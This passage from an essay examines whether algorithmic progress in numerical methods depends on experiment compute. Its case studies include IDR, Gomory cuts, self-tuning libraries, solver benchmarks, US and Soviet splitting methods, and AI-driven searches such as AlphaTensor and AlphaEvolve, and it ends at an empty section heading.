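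With n unknowns, by the same argument, the vectors first lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The requirement to be perpendicular to p then removes another dimension every two steps, until none is left after 2n steps. Sonneveld proved this after seeing it happen, and called it induced dimension reduction, or IDR. To solve Ax = b, one takes the residual as f and I − A as B, where I is the identity matrix. Each step then needs one multiplication by A. Unlike conjugate gradients, the method does not require A to be symmetric.

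Zemke (2010), in *IDR(s) and IDR(s)Eig in Parallel Computing*, ran the simplest form of the IDR method in ordinary computer arithmetic with 5, 20 and 100 unknowns. The example with five unknowns takes only about 400 multiplications, which a person could do by hand. With few unknowns, the method converged even where the basic iteration it was accelerating diverged. In some of the larger tests it diverged too, so a larger test might have hidden the effect. Sonneveld considered this form of the method too unstable to use and developed better ones.

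The method then had very little influence for a decade, for reasons unrelated to computing power. Gutknecht (2010) says in *IDR Explained* that it first appeared in three and a half pages of a twenty-page paper presented at a mechanics symposium in 1979. Few numerical analysts saw the paper, and even experts found the approach hard to follow. Sonneveld's conjugate gradient squared method of 1984 was easier to understand, and people adopted it quickly. In 1990 Henk van der Vorst presented a smoother variant, Bi-CGSTAB, which became the usual choice among solvers of its type for nonsymmetric systems. Sonneveld returned to IDR only after Zemke asked about it in 2006.

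The result was a version that keeps vectors perpendicular to s fixed vectors instead of one. Sonneveld and van Gijzen state in *IDR(s)* (2007) that, in exact arithmetic, this version solves a system with n unknowns in at most n + n/s multiplications by the matrix, compared with 2n for Bi-CGSTAB. With s = 4, the limit is 1.25n. Users stop long before either limit, so the comparison does not predict running times, but Gutknecht reports that the new method performed well on practical problems with small values of s.

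Sonneveld believes that he would not have discovered IDR if he had already seen the standard textbook on nonlinear equations, and that Bi-CGSTAB would then probably not exist either. His account is convincing, but it doesn't show that only an experiment could have led to these methods. Zemke quotes a 1950 footnote in which Cornelius Lanczos pointed out that one could multiply 2n times by A, instead of n times by A and n times by its transpose. In 1997, Man-Chung Yeung and Tony Chan derived a close relative of the 2007 method algebraically, by generalising Bi-CGSTAB. According to Gutknecht, every (s + 1)th residual of the two methods is the same, apart from possible differences in one set of parameters. Yeung and Chan's method gave very promising results, but its formulas were so complicated that few people used it. Sonneveld's accident led to a simpler way of thinking about the problem, and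 therefore to simpler programs.

### Gomory's cuts

In an integer program, some or all of the unknowns, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers. Dropping this requirement leaves a linear program, which is much easier to solve but often has a fractional solution. In 1958 Ralph Gomory showed how to derive an extra constraint, called a cut, that excludes the fractional solution without excluding any whole-number solution.

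Suppose we want to make y as large as possible, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers with

3x + 2y ≤ 6 and −3x + 2y ≤ 0.

The linear program gives x = 1, y = 1.5. To derive a cut, write s and t for the amounts by which the left-hand sides fall short of their limits, so that 3x + 2y + s = 6 and −3x + 2y + t = 0. Adding the two equations and dividing by 4 gives

y + s/4 + t/4 = 1.5.

If x and y are whole numbers, so are s and t, and neither s nor t can be negative. Therefore s/4 + t/4 is at least zero and equals 1.5 minus a whole number, so it must be at least 0.5. This inequality is the cut, and combined with the equation it gives y ≤ 1, a limit reached at x = 1, y = 1. The general rule is to take an equation from the solved linear program, replace every coefficient and the right-hand side with its fractional part, and change "equals" to "is at least".

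After the cut, several points have y = 1, and a linear programming solver might return the fractional point x = 2/3, y = 1, which would require another cut. Gomory proved that a finite number of cuts is always enough if they are chosen by certain rules, but his theorem gave no limit on that number. After joining IBM in 1959, he ran the method on more problems, and he later recalled that the results were unpredictable. Successive cuts often removed less and less, and rounding errors accumulated because the program computed each cut from earlier results. Most people came to regard the cuts as elegant but useless in practice.

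Commercial programs relied instead on branch and bound. In the example, this method would split the problem into two cases, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2, solve a linear program for each, and keep splitting where necessary. Combining it with Gomory's cuts seemed unattractive because a cut derived in one branch might exclude good solutions in another.

Egon Balas, Sebastián Ceria, Gérard Cornuéjols and N. Natraj tried combining Gomory cuts with branching anyway, and published *Gomory cuts revisited* in 1996. They used a 1960 version of the cuts that allows some variables to be fractional. For problems whose integer variables are all 0 or 1, they showed that a simple adjustment makes a cut from one branch valid in all the others. They also added cuts in rounds. If 50 variables that should be integers have fractional values, a program can add 50 cuts before solving the linear program again, instead of solving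 it after each cut. After a few rounds it starts branching, before the cuts become ineffective or rounding errors build up. Used this way, the cuts worked well on many standard problems.

Linear programming software had become much faster and more reliable since 1958, partly because machines were larger, so researchers could solve a problem again after every round of cuts and trust the answer. They also had a shared set of test problems, MIPLIB, first released in 1992, which did for integer programming what the Harwell-Boeing collection had done for sparse elimination. The adjustment that makes cuts valid in every branch was a mathematical result that could be found without a computer.

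Slower machines would have made these tests harder, since each one required solving many linear programs. But the tests were small enough for a university group to run in the early 1990s, and the group was testing one old idea in a better setting, not searching through thousands of possible methods. Somebody could probably have done this years earlier on smaller problems, although unreliable linear programming software might have spoiled the results.

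Gomory's cuts were one of many neglected ideas. Robert Bixby, who wrote the original version of the commercial solver CPLEX, and his colleagues reported that commercial programs used very little of the integer programming theory developed over about thirty years. For most of that time, the software was not limited by a shortage of mathematical ideas. In the late 1990s, Bixby's team went through the literature systematically and implemented the ideas that looked promising. When they later switched off one family of cuts at a time, removing Gomory's slowed the solver the most, by a factor of about 2.5. Implementing and testing so many ideas took computing time, but it also took skilled programmers and a company with a reason to pay them.

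### Programs that tune themselves

The fastest way to organise a calculation differs from one processor to another, so ATLAS and FFTW, both from the late 1990s, try variants automatically. Dongarra, one of the developers of ATLAS, says that new kinds of hardware have forced programmers to rewrite numerical libraries about once a decade, and that automatic tuning could provide speed on many machines "without heroic programming efforts".

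ATLAS, which Clint Whaley, Antoine Petitet and Dongarra developed at the University of Tennessee, mainly tunes matrix multiplication. A fast program divides the matrices into blocks that fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and divides those blocks into pieces that fit in its registers, which hold the numbers used in arithmetic. During installation, ATLAS measures basic properties of the processor, such as cache size. It then generates many versions of the central routine with different block sizes, piece shapes and orders of operations, times them, and keeps the fastest.

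Suppose ATLAS has to choose among 17 possible block sizes, 64 shapes for the smaller pieces, 5 ways of writing out the inner loop and 6 ways of ordering the instructions. Trying every combination would take 32,640 tests, or about nine hours at one second each. ATLAS instead varies one group of settings at a time while holding the others fixed, which would take only 92 tests. This can miss the best combination, because the best block size may depend on the other settings, but it usually finds a good one.

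FFTW, by Matteo Frigo and Steven Johnson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform builds a large transform from smaller ones. A transform of 1,024 points can be split into 2 × 512, 4 × 256 and so on, and each part can be split again, so there are 512 ordered ways to write 1,024 as a product of powers of two. FFTW times the options for small sizes first and reuses the fastest ones in larger sizes, so it needs only about 55 timings. This assumes that the fastest method for 256 points alone is also the fastest as part of a larger transform, which isn't always true because the larger calculation may leave different data in the cache.

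Both libraries often matched or beat the routines that hardware manufacturers had hand-tuned for their own machines, and were often several times faster than straightforward programs. ATLAS's gains spread widely because other software depends on matrix multiplication. LAPACK, a standard dense linear algebra library that relies on such routines, has averaged about 6.4 million downloads a year, according to Dongarra.

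But the searches did not change how the number of operations grows with problem size. After tuning, standard multiplication of two n × n matrices still takes about 2n³ operations, and the fast Fourier transform of n points still takes a number proportional to n log n. A routine that tuning makes five times faster on a small problem is roughly five times faster on a large one too, whereas multigrid's advantage over elimination keeps growing with problem size. The program that generates FFTW's basic routines did produce some algorithms with fewer operations, and Frigo reported that it had unexpectedly found methods nobody had published, but it found them by simplifying formulas algebraically rather than by timing code.

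Installing ATLAS typically took between several minutes and a few hours on the machine that was going to use it. That was short compared with the running time of the calculations it would speed up, but the timing experiments still depended on fast computers. On a machine a thousand times slower, a one-hour search would take six weeks, although shorter timing runs would reduce this.

Theory could have replaced much of the search even here. In 2005 Kamen Yotov and colleagues replaced ATLAS's search with a model of the processor, which calculated the settings from facts such as the cache size and the number of registers. On most of the machines they tried, the resulting programs were nearly as fast as the ones ATLAS had found by timing. The model needed hardly any experiment compute, but somebody had to understand the processors well enough to write it.

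## What happens to algorithms when computing power varies, over time and between countries

Computing power has varied over time and between countries, and Soviet researchers often had weaker machines than their American colleagues. If cheap experiments drive algorithmic progress, algorithms should have improved faster when and where researchers had more computing power.

### Measuring algorithms against hardware

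*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

The evidence behind this range is uneven. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Grace used 190,074 timings from three of the regular SAT competitions and found that solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year. Progress looked much faster on problems that people picked afterwards. The physics figures came from a report arguing for large simulations, so Grace suspected that its writers had chosen flattering examples. In one example, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better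 algorithms sped them up another ten-millionfold. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence".

To avoid hand-picking examples, Sherry and Thompson (2021) went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with problem size than its predecessors' did. For 110 families, they could compare the yearly improvement with that of processors.

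| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 15% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These calculations ignore constant factors, which badly misled people about multigrid. Sherry and Thompson therefore counted the steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that the constants made little difference. However, they left out methods that give approximate answers, and usually special cases such as sparse matrices, so their data probably exclude multigrid and conjugate gradients.

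*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new commercial solvers on the same modern computer, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. The new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed integer programs (MIPs), in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. To measure hardware separately, the team ran an unchanged program on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on the modern computer. Its average time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, making the modern computer about 20 times faster. Hardware improvements therefore sped up linear programs more than algorithmic improvements did, while the reverse was true for MIPs.

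But the factor of 50 covers only the 105 MIPs, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. On the 2017 edition of the MIPLIB test set, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a day on the modern machine, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average for these. There is no correct way to turn such failures into a speedup. Counting each failure as a run that lasted as long as the time limit gives an overall gain of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125. The algorithmic gain can therefore be twice the hardware gain or 400 times it for the same solvers and problems, depending on how failures are counted.

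*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a cleaner test for SAT. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider restored twenty-year-old computers and found that 2019 solvers running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers running on 2019 hardware.

### Where the 43,000-fold gain comes from

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. The advisers attributed a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of Sherry and Thompson's study, reproduces the passage.

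Their source was the mathematician Martin Grötschel. In a lecture, Grötschel acknowledged taking much of the information, and some of the slides, from Robert Bixby, who founded the solver companies CPLEX and Gurobi. The measurement appears in Bixby's slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4 to solve one linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, so the 2003 version was about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

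Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous 82-year figure appears to be a real measurement scaled up by a round number for hardware. The factor for algorithms is sound, but it describes a single problem. CPLEX achieved that speedup by carrying out an old method much better. Bixby identifies it as the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the result as it goes.

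Other problems gained far less. Slides from an optimization course, CO@Work (2009), describe a planning problem with 25,000 constraints that took the 1988 version of CPLEX more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. Almost all of this speedup, at least 200-fold in total, came by 1994, when CPLEX used the dual simplex method instead of the primal one. Grötschel (2024) writes in *Optimization and OR* that the dual method dates from 1954 and is now the most widely used way to solve linear programs.

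Problem size also matters. The next table gives times for linear programs that plan the airlift of patients and all have the same structure.

| Constraints | CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | CPLEX 8.0 (2002) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,953 | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 4 |
| 16,558 | 209 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 80 |
| 66,844 | 16 hours | 79 seconds | 743 |
| 114,944 | 3.9 days | 198 seconds | 1,695 |

The old version's running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of constraints, and the new version's roughly as the square. The reported speedup can therefore range from 4 to 1,695, depending on which row is chosen.

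### Why the two trends look alike

Hanson took the similar rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as a sign that better hardware lets people test more ideas. But an unchanged algorithm can produce the same pattern, because its advantage over an older one grows with problem size, and better hardware lets users solve larger problems. How closely algorithmic progress then appears to match hardware progress depends on which two algorithms are compared.

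Suppose an old method takes work proportional to n^p and a new one n^q, where n is the problem size, and users always solve the largest problem that the new method can finish overnight. If machines become S times faster, n grows by a factor of S^(1/q). The new method's advantage is proportional to n^(p−q), so it grows by a factor of S^((p−q)/q). For multigrid, q is 1, so its advantage grows in proportion to S when compared with banded elimination (p = 2), and to the square root of S when compared with over-relaxation (p = 1.5).

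| Machine speed | Unknowns solved overnight | Advantage over banded elimination | Advantage over over-relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Multigrid is the same algorithm in every row, yet as hardware improved a thousandfold, algorithms would seem to have improved by another factor of 1,000 by one comparison and 32 by the other. On a logarithmic scale, these gains are 100% and 50% of the hardware gain, the two ends of Grace's range. The match is a coincidence, since a different pair of methods would give a different percentage, but it shows how easily one invention can produce such a figure.

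This can't explain gains on a fixed set of problems, like those Koch and colleagues measured. But even a fixed set depends on the hardware of its time. Koch and colleagues point out that people rarely submit a problem they solved quickly on the first attempt. People also avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers can't handle.

When Sherry and Thompson held problem size fixed, they found that algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps, while processors improved smoothly. The median algorithm family kept up with hardware only for problems with about a trillion items. So the similarity between algorithmic and hardware progress that Hanson set out to explain is partly a result of which algorithms and problem sizes people look at.

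A further difficulty is that any two steadily growing quantities correlate. If processors become 40% faster every year and solvers 20% faster, each doubling of processor speed will coincide with a 46% gain in solver speed, whether or not one causes the other. The numbers of programmers and customers and the money spent on software also grew, so each would correlate with solver speed just as well.

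Comparing algorithm families that had the same hardware is more informative. The same improving computers were available for all of Sherry and Thompson's families, yet nearly half of them barely progressed, so cheaper computing alone was not enough to improve algorithms. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, when they had far more computing power. Some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum by then, and the easy ideas may have run out. These data are also biased towards thinking over testing, because a mathematician can establish a better growth rate by proof. They are weak evidence about heuristics that people improve by trial and error.

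MIP solvers are the best place to look for algorithmic progress that needed experiments. Koch and colleagues describe how reordering a problem's constraints can change a solver's running time, sometimes drastically, so a developer cannot judge a new idea from a few runs. Suppose an idea makes a solver 5% faster on average, but running times on individual problems vary randomly by about 50%. Averaging over 100 problems leaves an error of about 5%, as large as the effect, and averaging over 400 leaves 2.5%. Detecting a 1% improvement equally well would take 25 times as many problems. Koch and colleagues also found that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than earlier ideas did, so the number of tests needed keeps rising.

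Bixby compared CPLEX versions on 1,852 problems from real applications, with a time limit of 30,000 seconds each. Running them all once could take up to 643 days on a single machine. Tests of multigrid in the 1970s took seconds, and tests of minimum-degree orderings in the 1980s took hours. On processors a thousand times slower, Bixby's run could take 1,760 years, so developers would have had to test on much smaller problems. Much of the progress in MIP came from small gains that they could hardly have confirmed on such problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes the overall gain to decades of incremental improvements rather than to any single technique.

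### When processors stopped getting much faster

Hardware growth slowed abruptly in the mid-2000s, which gives a rough test of the experimental explanation. KDnuggets' *The Algorithm that Runs the World Can Now Run More of It* (2014) reports that processor clock speeds rose about 40-fold between the 1990s and 2004, then only 5% in the next ten years. Manufacturers put more cores on each chip instead. Individual cores still improved in other ways, but the 20-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured over two decades amounts to only 16% a year, compared with 58% a year for the thousandfold gain that the president's advisers assumed for 1988 to 2003.

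*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* predicts that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, serial algorithms should improve more slowly once single processors improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms should improve as fast as before.

Bixby wrote in 2015 that there had been little progress in linear programming since 2004, which fits the prediction. But he also reported that practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, and that it was the obstacle in only about 2% of mixed-integer programs. Demand for faster methods fell at about the same time as hardware growth slowed, so either could explain the pause.

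Measurements conflict on whether progress on MIPs has slowed. By Bixby's figures, CPLEX became 29,530 times faster between 1991 and 2007, or 90% a year. Gurobi became 38.6 times faster between 2009 and 2015, or about 80% a year, which is only slightly slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. Koch and colleagues cite two studies of CPLEX that show a sharp slowdown. The 2002 version was about 12 times faster than the 1997 version, a gain of 64% a year, while the 2012 version was 4.7 times faster than the 2002 version, a gain of 17% a year.

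However, the two CPLEX studies used different test problems, and the earlier period includes the years when Bixby's team implemented a backlog of published theory, including Gomory's cuts. Bixby and two other leading CPLEX developers then left to start Gurobi in 2008. CPLEX's progress could have slowed because few unused ideas remained or because these developers had left, even without any change in hardware. By 2022, Koch and colleagues considered hardware gains mostly exhausted, while solvers were still improving significantly with every release.

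Slower growth in processor speed didn't slow the growth of experiment compute, because a developer with 1,852 test problems can run them on 1,852 cores at once, and cores kept getting cheaper. The slowdown mainly affected users who wanted to solve one hard problem quickly. Branch and bound splits such a problem into smaller ones that separate cores can share, but better algorithms now leave fewer of them. Among the 339 MIPs in the study by Koch and colleagues, the old solvers finished two without any splitting and the new ones finished 25, and extra cores help much less on problems solved this way.

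As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear programming solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), which suit dense matrices rather than the extremely sparse ones that solvers work with. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that GPUs are now increasingly effective on linear programs. This change agrees with Hanson's prediction for parallel algorithms, but we would also expect it if new hardware simply made different methods worthwhile, as vector computers did for sparse elimination.

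### Alternating directions

Comparing countries might separate the effect of hardware from the general growth of computing. A suitable example is a group of methods that appeared in both the United States and the Soviet Union within a few years. They began with problems such as the flow of heat through a plate, which follows the equation

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y².

An explicit method computes the next temperatures directly from the current ones. It is simple, but errors grow without limit unless the time step is at most h²/4, where h is the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.01, it needs at least 40,000 steps per unit of time. An implicit method calculates the change at each step from the next temperatures, which are still unknown. It is stable with steps of any length, but each step requires solving a large linear system much like the Poisson problem.

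Donald Peaceman and Henry Rachford worked at Humble Oil, which needed to simulate the flow of fluids underground. In 1955 they published a compromise, the alternating direction method. It divides each step Δt into two halves. If u is the old temperature, u* the temperature halfway and u′ the new one, then

(u* − u) / (Δt/2) = ∂²u*/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²,

(u′ − u*) / (Δt/2) = ∂²u*/∂x² + ∂²u′/∂y².

In the first half-step, the unknown u* appears only in the derivative along x, so each equation involves a point and its left and right neighbours, and each row of the grid forms its own small system. Elimination solves each system without fill-in, using about eight operations per unknown. The second half-step does the same for the columns.

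The method is stable because the two half-steps compensate for each other. On a grid, the second derivative along x multiplies a wave by some number −A, and the one along y multiplies it by −B, where A and B are not negative. Writing a for AΔt/2 and b for BΔt/2, a full step multiplies the wave by

(1 − b)/(1 + a) × (1 − a)/(1 + b).

Swapping the denominators gives (1 − a)/(1 + a) times (1 − b)/(1 + b), and neither factor can exceed 1 in size. For example, a wave with a = 0.1 and b = 10 is smooth along x and rough along y. The first half-step multiplies its size by 8.2 and the second divides it by 12, so it shrinks by a third overall. Repeating the steps until the temperatures stop changing solves the Poisson problem, so this is also an iterative method for linear systems.

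Soviet mathematicians, including Alexander Samarskii, Gurii Marchuk and Nikolai Yanenko, developed related splitting methods. In the simplest version, heat flows only along x for one full time step, then only along y for another. A step multiplies a wave by 1/((1 + 2a)(1 + 2b)), whereas the fully implicit method multiplies it by 1/(1 + 2a + 2b). The denominators differ by 4ab, which shrinks a hundredfold when the time step shrinks tenfold. A third dimension adds another factor of the same kind, so the method stays stable. In his plenary lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Marchuk (1970) explained the underlying principle that the separate parts of a step need not approximate the original equation, as long as the whole step does.

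### Whether scarcity helped

*Algorithmic Resilience Under Resource Constraints* (2026) argues that scarce computing encouraged Soviet mathematicians to develop splitting methods more systematically than their Western colleagues did. In this account, scarcity reinforced an existing taste for general theory but did not create the methods. Splitting suits a computer with little memory. A three-dimensional grid with 100 points along each side has a million unknowns, but a program that works on one line at a time needs only about 500 numbers in memory for each solve.

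To show the scarcity, the article compares the Soviet BESM-6 with the American CDC 6600. The BESM-6 could store 32,768 numbers in its main memory. The CDC 6600 could store 131,072 and was three to ten times faster. But the BESM-6 can't have shaped these methods, because they existed before it did. The article's own table dates production of the BESM-6 to between 1968 and 1987. It dates Samarskii's early work on splitting to 1957–1960, Marchuk's to 1962 and Yanenko's book on splitting to 1967. The million unknowns also wouldn't have fitted in the main memory of either machine.

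The comparison should be between machines of the 1950s, when American ones were small too. Grötschel describes the first commercial program for linear programming, which ran on an IBM card-programmed calculator in 1954. The largest problem it solved had 71 variables and 26 constraints and took eight hours. Peaceman and Rachford published a year later. If scarce computing encourages people to split large problems into small ones, it could have done so in Texas as well as in Novosibirsk.

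Marchuk's 1970 lecture also complicates this account. He credited Douglas, Peaceman and Rachford with the alternating direction method and said that Soviet mathematicians developed splitting "later". The Soviet discovery could still have been independent, as the article proposes, since Marchuk may have been listing results in order of publication. But many of the people he named as developing the theory of alternating directions were American, and he credited French mathematicians with justifying several of the newer splitting methods. The article itself describes the French proofs as validating methods that Soviet researchers had used pragmatically, which is hard to reconcile with a distinctively Soviet preference for theory.

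Marchuk offered a better example of scarcity leading to theory. The Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many samples. Marchuk said that the method was effective only on very fast computers, and that its theory had improved despite the difficulties of using it on slower ones and "maybe, due to them". Theorists found ways to choose and weight the samples so that each one was more informative. If they reduce the typical error of a single sample tenfold, a calculation needs only a hundredth as many samples for the same accuracy. Theory replaced computing power for production runs in this case, but Marchuk was only guessing that slow computers had helped bring the theory about. In the same lecture he said that every new stage of computer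 technology had influenced the field's methods.

A weaker machine allows fewer tests, which should slow the discovery of algorithms, but it also gives people more reason to look for efficient ones. Soviet researchers experienced both effects, along with different training, military secrecy and limited contact with the West. Fedorenko's early proof for multigrid, and its long neglect, could reflect any of these. Comparisons over time are also confounded, because hardware for tests and production runs improved together. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of experiment compute, because none involves groups that had the same machine for production runs but different amounts of machine time for tests.

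## Algorithms found by AI systems and automated search

Nobody recorded how many ideas Brandt or Fedorenko tried and dropped. When a computer discovers an algorithm, its operators can count the candidates, test runs and words of reasoning, so these cases show more directly what compute can achieve. Some systems propose candidates, use experiment compute to run them and keep the best, while others use reasoning compute to work out a proof.

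### Proposing candidates and running them

Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications by the schoolbook rule. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries so that one product serves several entries of the answer. For example, the top right entry of AB is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which Strassen's method computes as

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

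The a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, and both products also help form other entries. A program can treat the blocks of a large matrix as single entries and apply the rule again inside each block, so the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. Applying the rule at two levels multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presents AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for such schemes by playing a game. The board is a table of numbers recording which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication from the table. The game ends when the table contains only zeros, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications in the scheme. For 4 by 4 matrices, a move sets 48 coefficients, each an integer from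 −2 to 2, so there are 5⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10³³, possible moves. A neural network suggested promising moves, a tree search looked ahead, and the network learned from the games it played. AlphaTensor found a 4 by 4 scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that searches over programs. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to their code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and later prompts draw on the high-scoring ones. For matrix multiplication, the evolving program searched for multiplication schemes, and its score depended on how few multiplications it could reach from many random starting points. One of the resulting schemes multiplies 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement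 in 56 years on the previous best of 49 for that setting. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes.

Verifying the 48-multiplication scheme takes only a few hundred thousand operations, because the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. Nearly all the compute went into finding the scheme. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from the language model, which makes it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. Evaluating a thousand candidates for that long would take 100,000 compute-hours. On machines a thousand times slower, each evaluation would take about 11 years of compute time, and this type of search would hardly be possible for problems that need such long evaluations.

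The new scheme is only a small improvement. Applied repeatedly, it lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it saves 10% of the multiplications, but the extra additions could easily cancel that saving. AlphaEvolve's gains in production code were more useful, and they resemble those of ATLAS, the library that tunes itself by timing variants. A better rule for dividing matrices into blocks made one routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

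Searches that use less computing power can also find competitive algorithms. Within about a week of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved its record for 5 by 5 matrices, again where 1 + 1 = 0, from 96 multiplications to 95. They used a simpler computer search that rewrites known schemes step by step.

### Solvers designed or learned by machine

A multigrid program involves many choices, such as which smoother to use on each grid and when to move between grids. People usually choose a standard pattern, such as going once from the finest grid to the coarsest and back. Schmitt, Kuckuk and Köstler used a computer to evolve the pattern instead. Their system represents each solver as a tree of mathematical expressions, and grammar rules ensure that every tree is a valid multigrid method. The system then combines and mutates the best trees to produce new ones.

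The two versions of this system evaluate candidates differently. In *Constructing Efficient Multigrid Solvers with Genetic Programming* (2020), the system predicted each solver's convergence with local mode analysis, the Fourier calculation that Brandt did on paper, and predicted its speed with a model of the processor. In *EvoStencils* (2021), it generated code for every candidate and timed it, spreading the work over many computers. Both versions found solvers that beat standard cycles, and the later one did so on problems with up to 16 million unknowns. Theory could therefore replace most of the test runs, although timing captures effects that the models leave out.

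Parthasarathy, Mitchell and Köstler extended the idea to algebraic multigrid in *Evolving Algebraic Multigrid Methods Using Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2024). They worked in hypre, a library widely used on supercomputers. The evolved cycles choose a different smoother and weight at each step, and they ran faster than hypre's standard cycles on a three-dimensional test problem and in a physics simulation. All of these searches reduce the constant factor but not the growth rate, which multigrid had already brought down to n.

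In *Graph Neural Preconditioners for Iterative Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems* (2025), Jie Chen trains a small neural network for each matrix to map right-hand sides to approximate solutions, then uses the network as a preconditioner in an iterative method. On more than 800 matrices, its construction time was more predictable than that of incomplete factorisation or algebraic multigrid, and sometimes much shorter. Chen recommends it mainly for matrices on which the usual preconditioners do badly.

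Other groups train one network to predict incomplete factorisations for a whole family of matrices. This saves time overall only if people solve enough systems. If training takes ten hours and saves a second per solve, it takes 36,000 solves to recover the training time. These networks also have a mathematical limit, which Trifonov, Muravleva and Oseledets describe in *Message-Passing GNNs Fail to Approximate Sparse Triangular Factorizations* (2025). Each layer passes information only between linked unknowns, so ten layers reach ten grid points away, while the best factorisation may depend on entries at the far side of the grid. Gauss-Seidel is slow on large grids for the same reason. The paper's tests confirmed that current networks struggle with matrices that have these long-range dependencies. More training runs on the same design would not remove the limit.

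Many claims in this field were too optimistic because researchers compared their new methods with weak baselines. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and found that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. They ask for comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient method for the problem. They also found signs that researchers tended not to publish negative results.

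The Poisson problem shows how much a reported speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose a learned solver takes 1,000 operations per unknown on a grid of a million points. It would be 20 times slower than multigrid, a method from the 1970s that needs only about 50 operations per unknown. An article could still truthfully report that the learned solver is more than a thousand times faster than Gauss-Seidel.

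Language models can now write solvers. In *CodePDE* (2025), Li, Marwah and colleagues had models write programs for several standard differential equations, run them, read the error messages and revise the code. They scored the programs mainly on accuracy, so the results show that a model can do a numerical programmer's work but leave open whether it can outdo a tuned library. Stronger evidence on speed comes from related scientific software. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in just under four weeks, Claude made more than 30 open-source models of proteins and other molecules run about four times faster on average. The baseline was the published code, whose developers may have cared more about accuracy than speed, so some of the gain could be what any skilled programmer would have found in a month.

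### Reasoning to a proof

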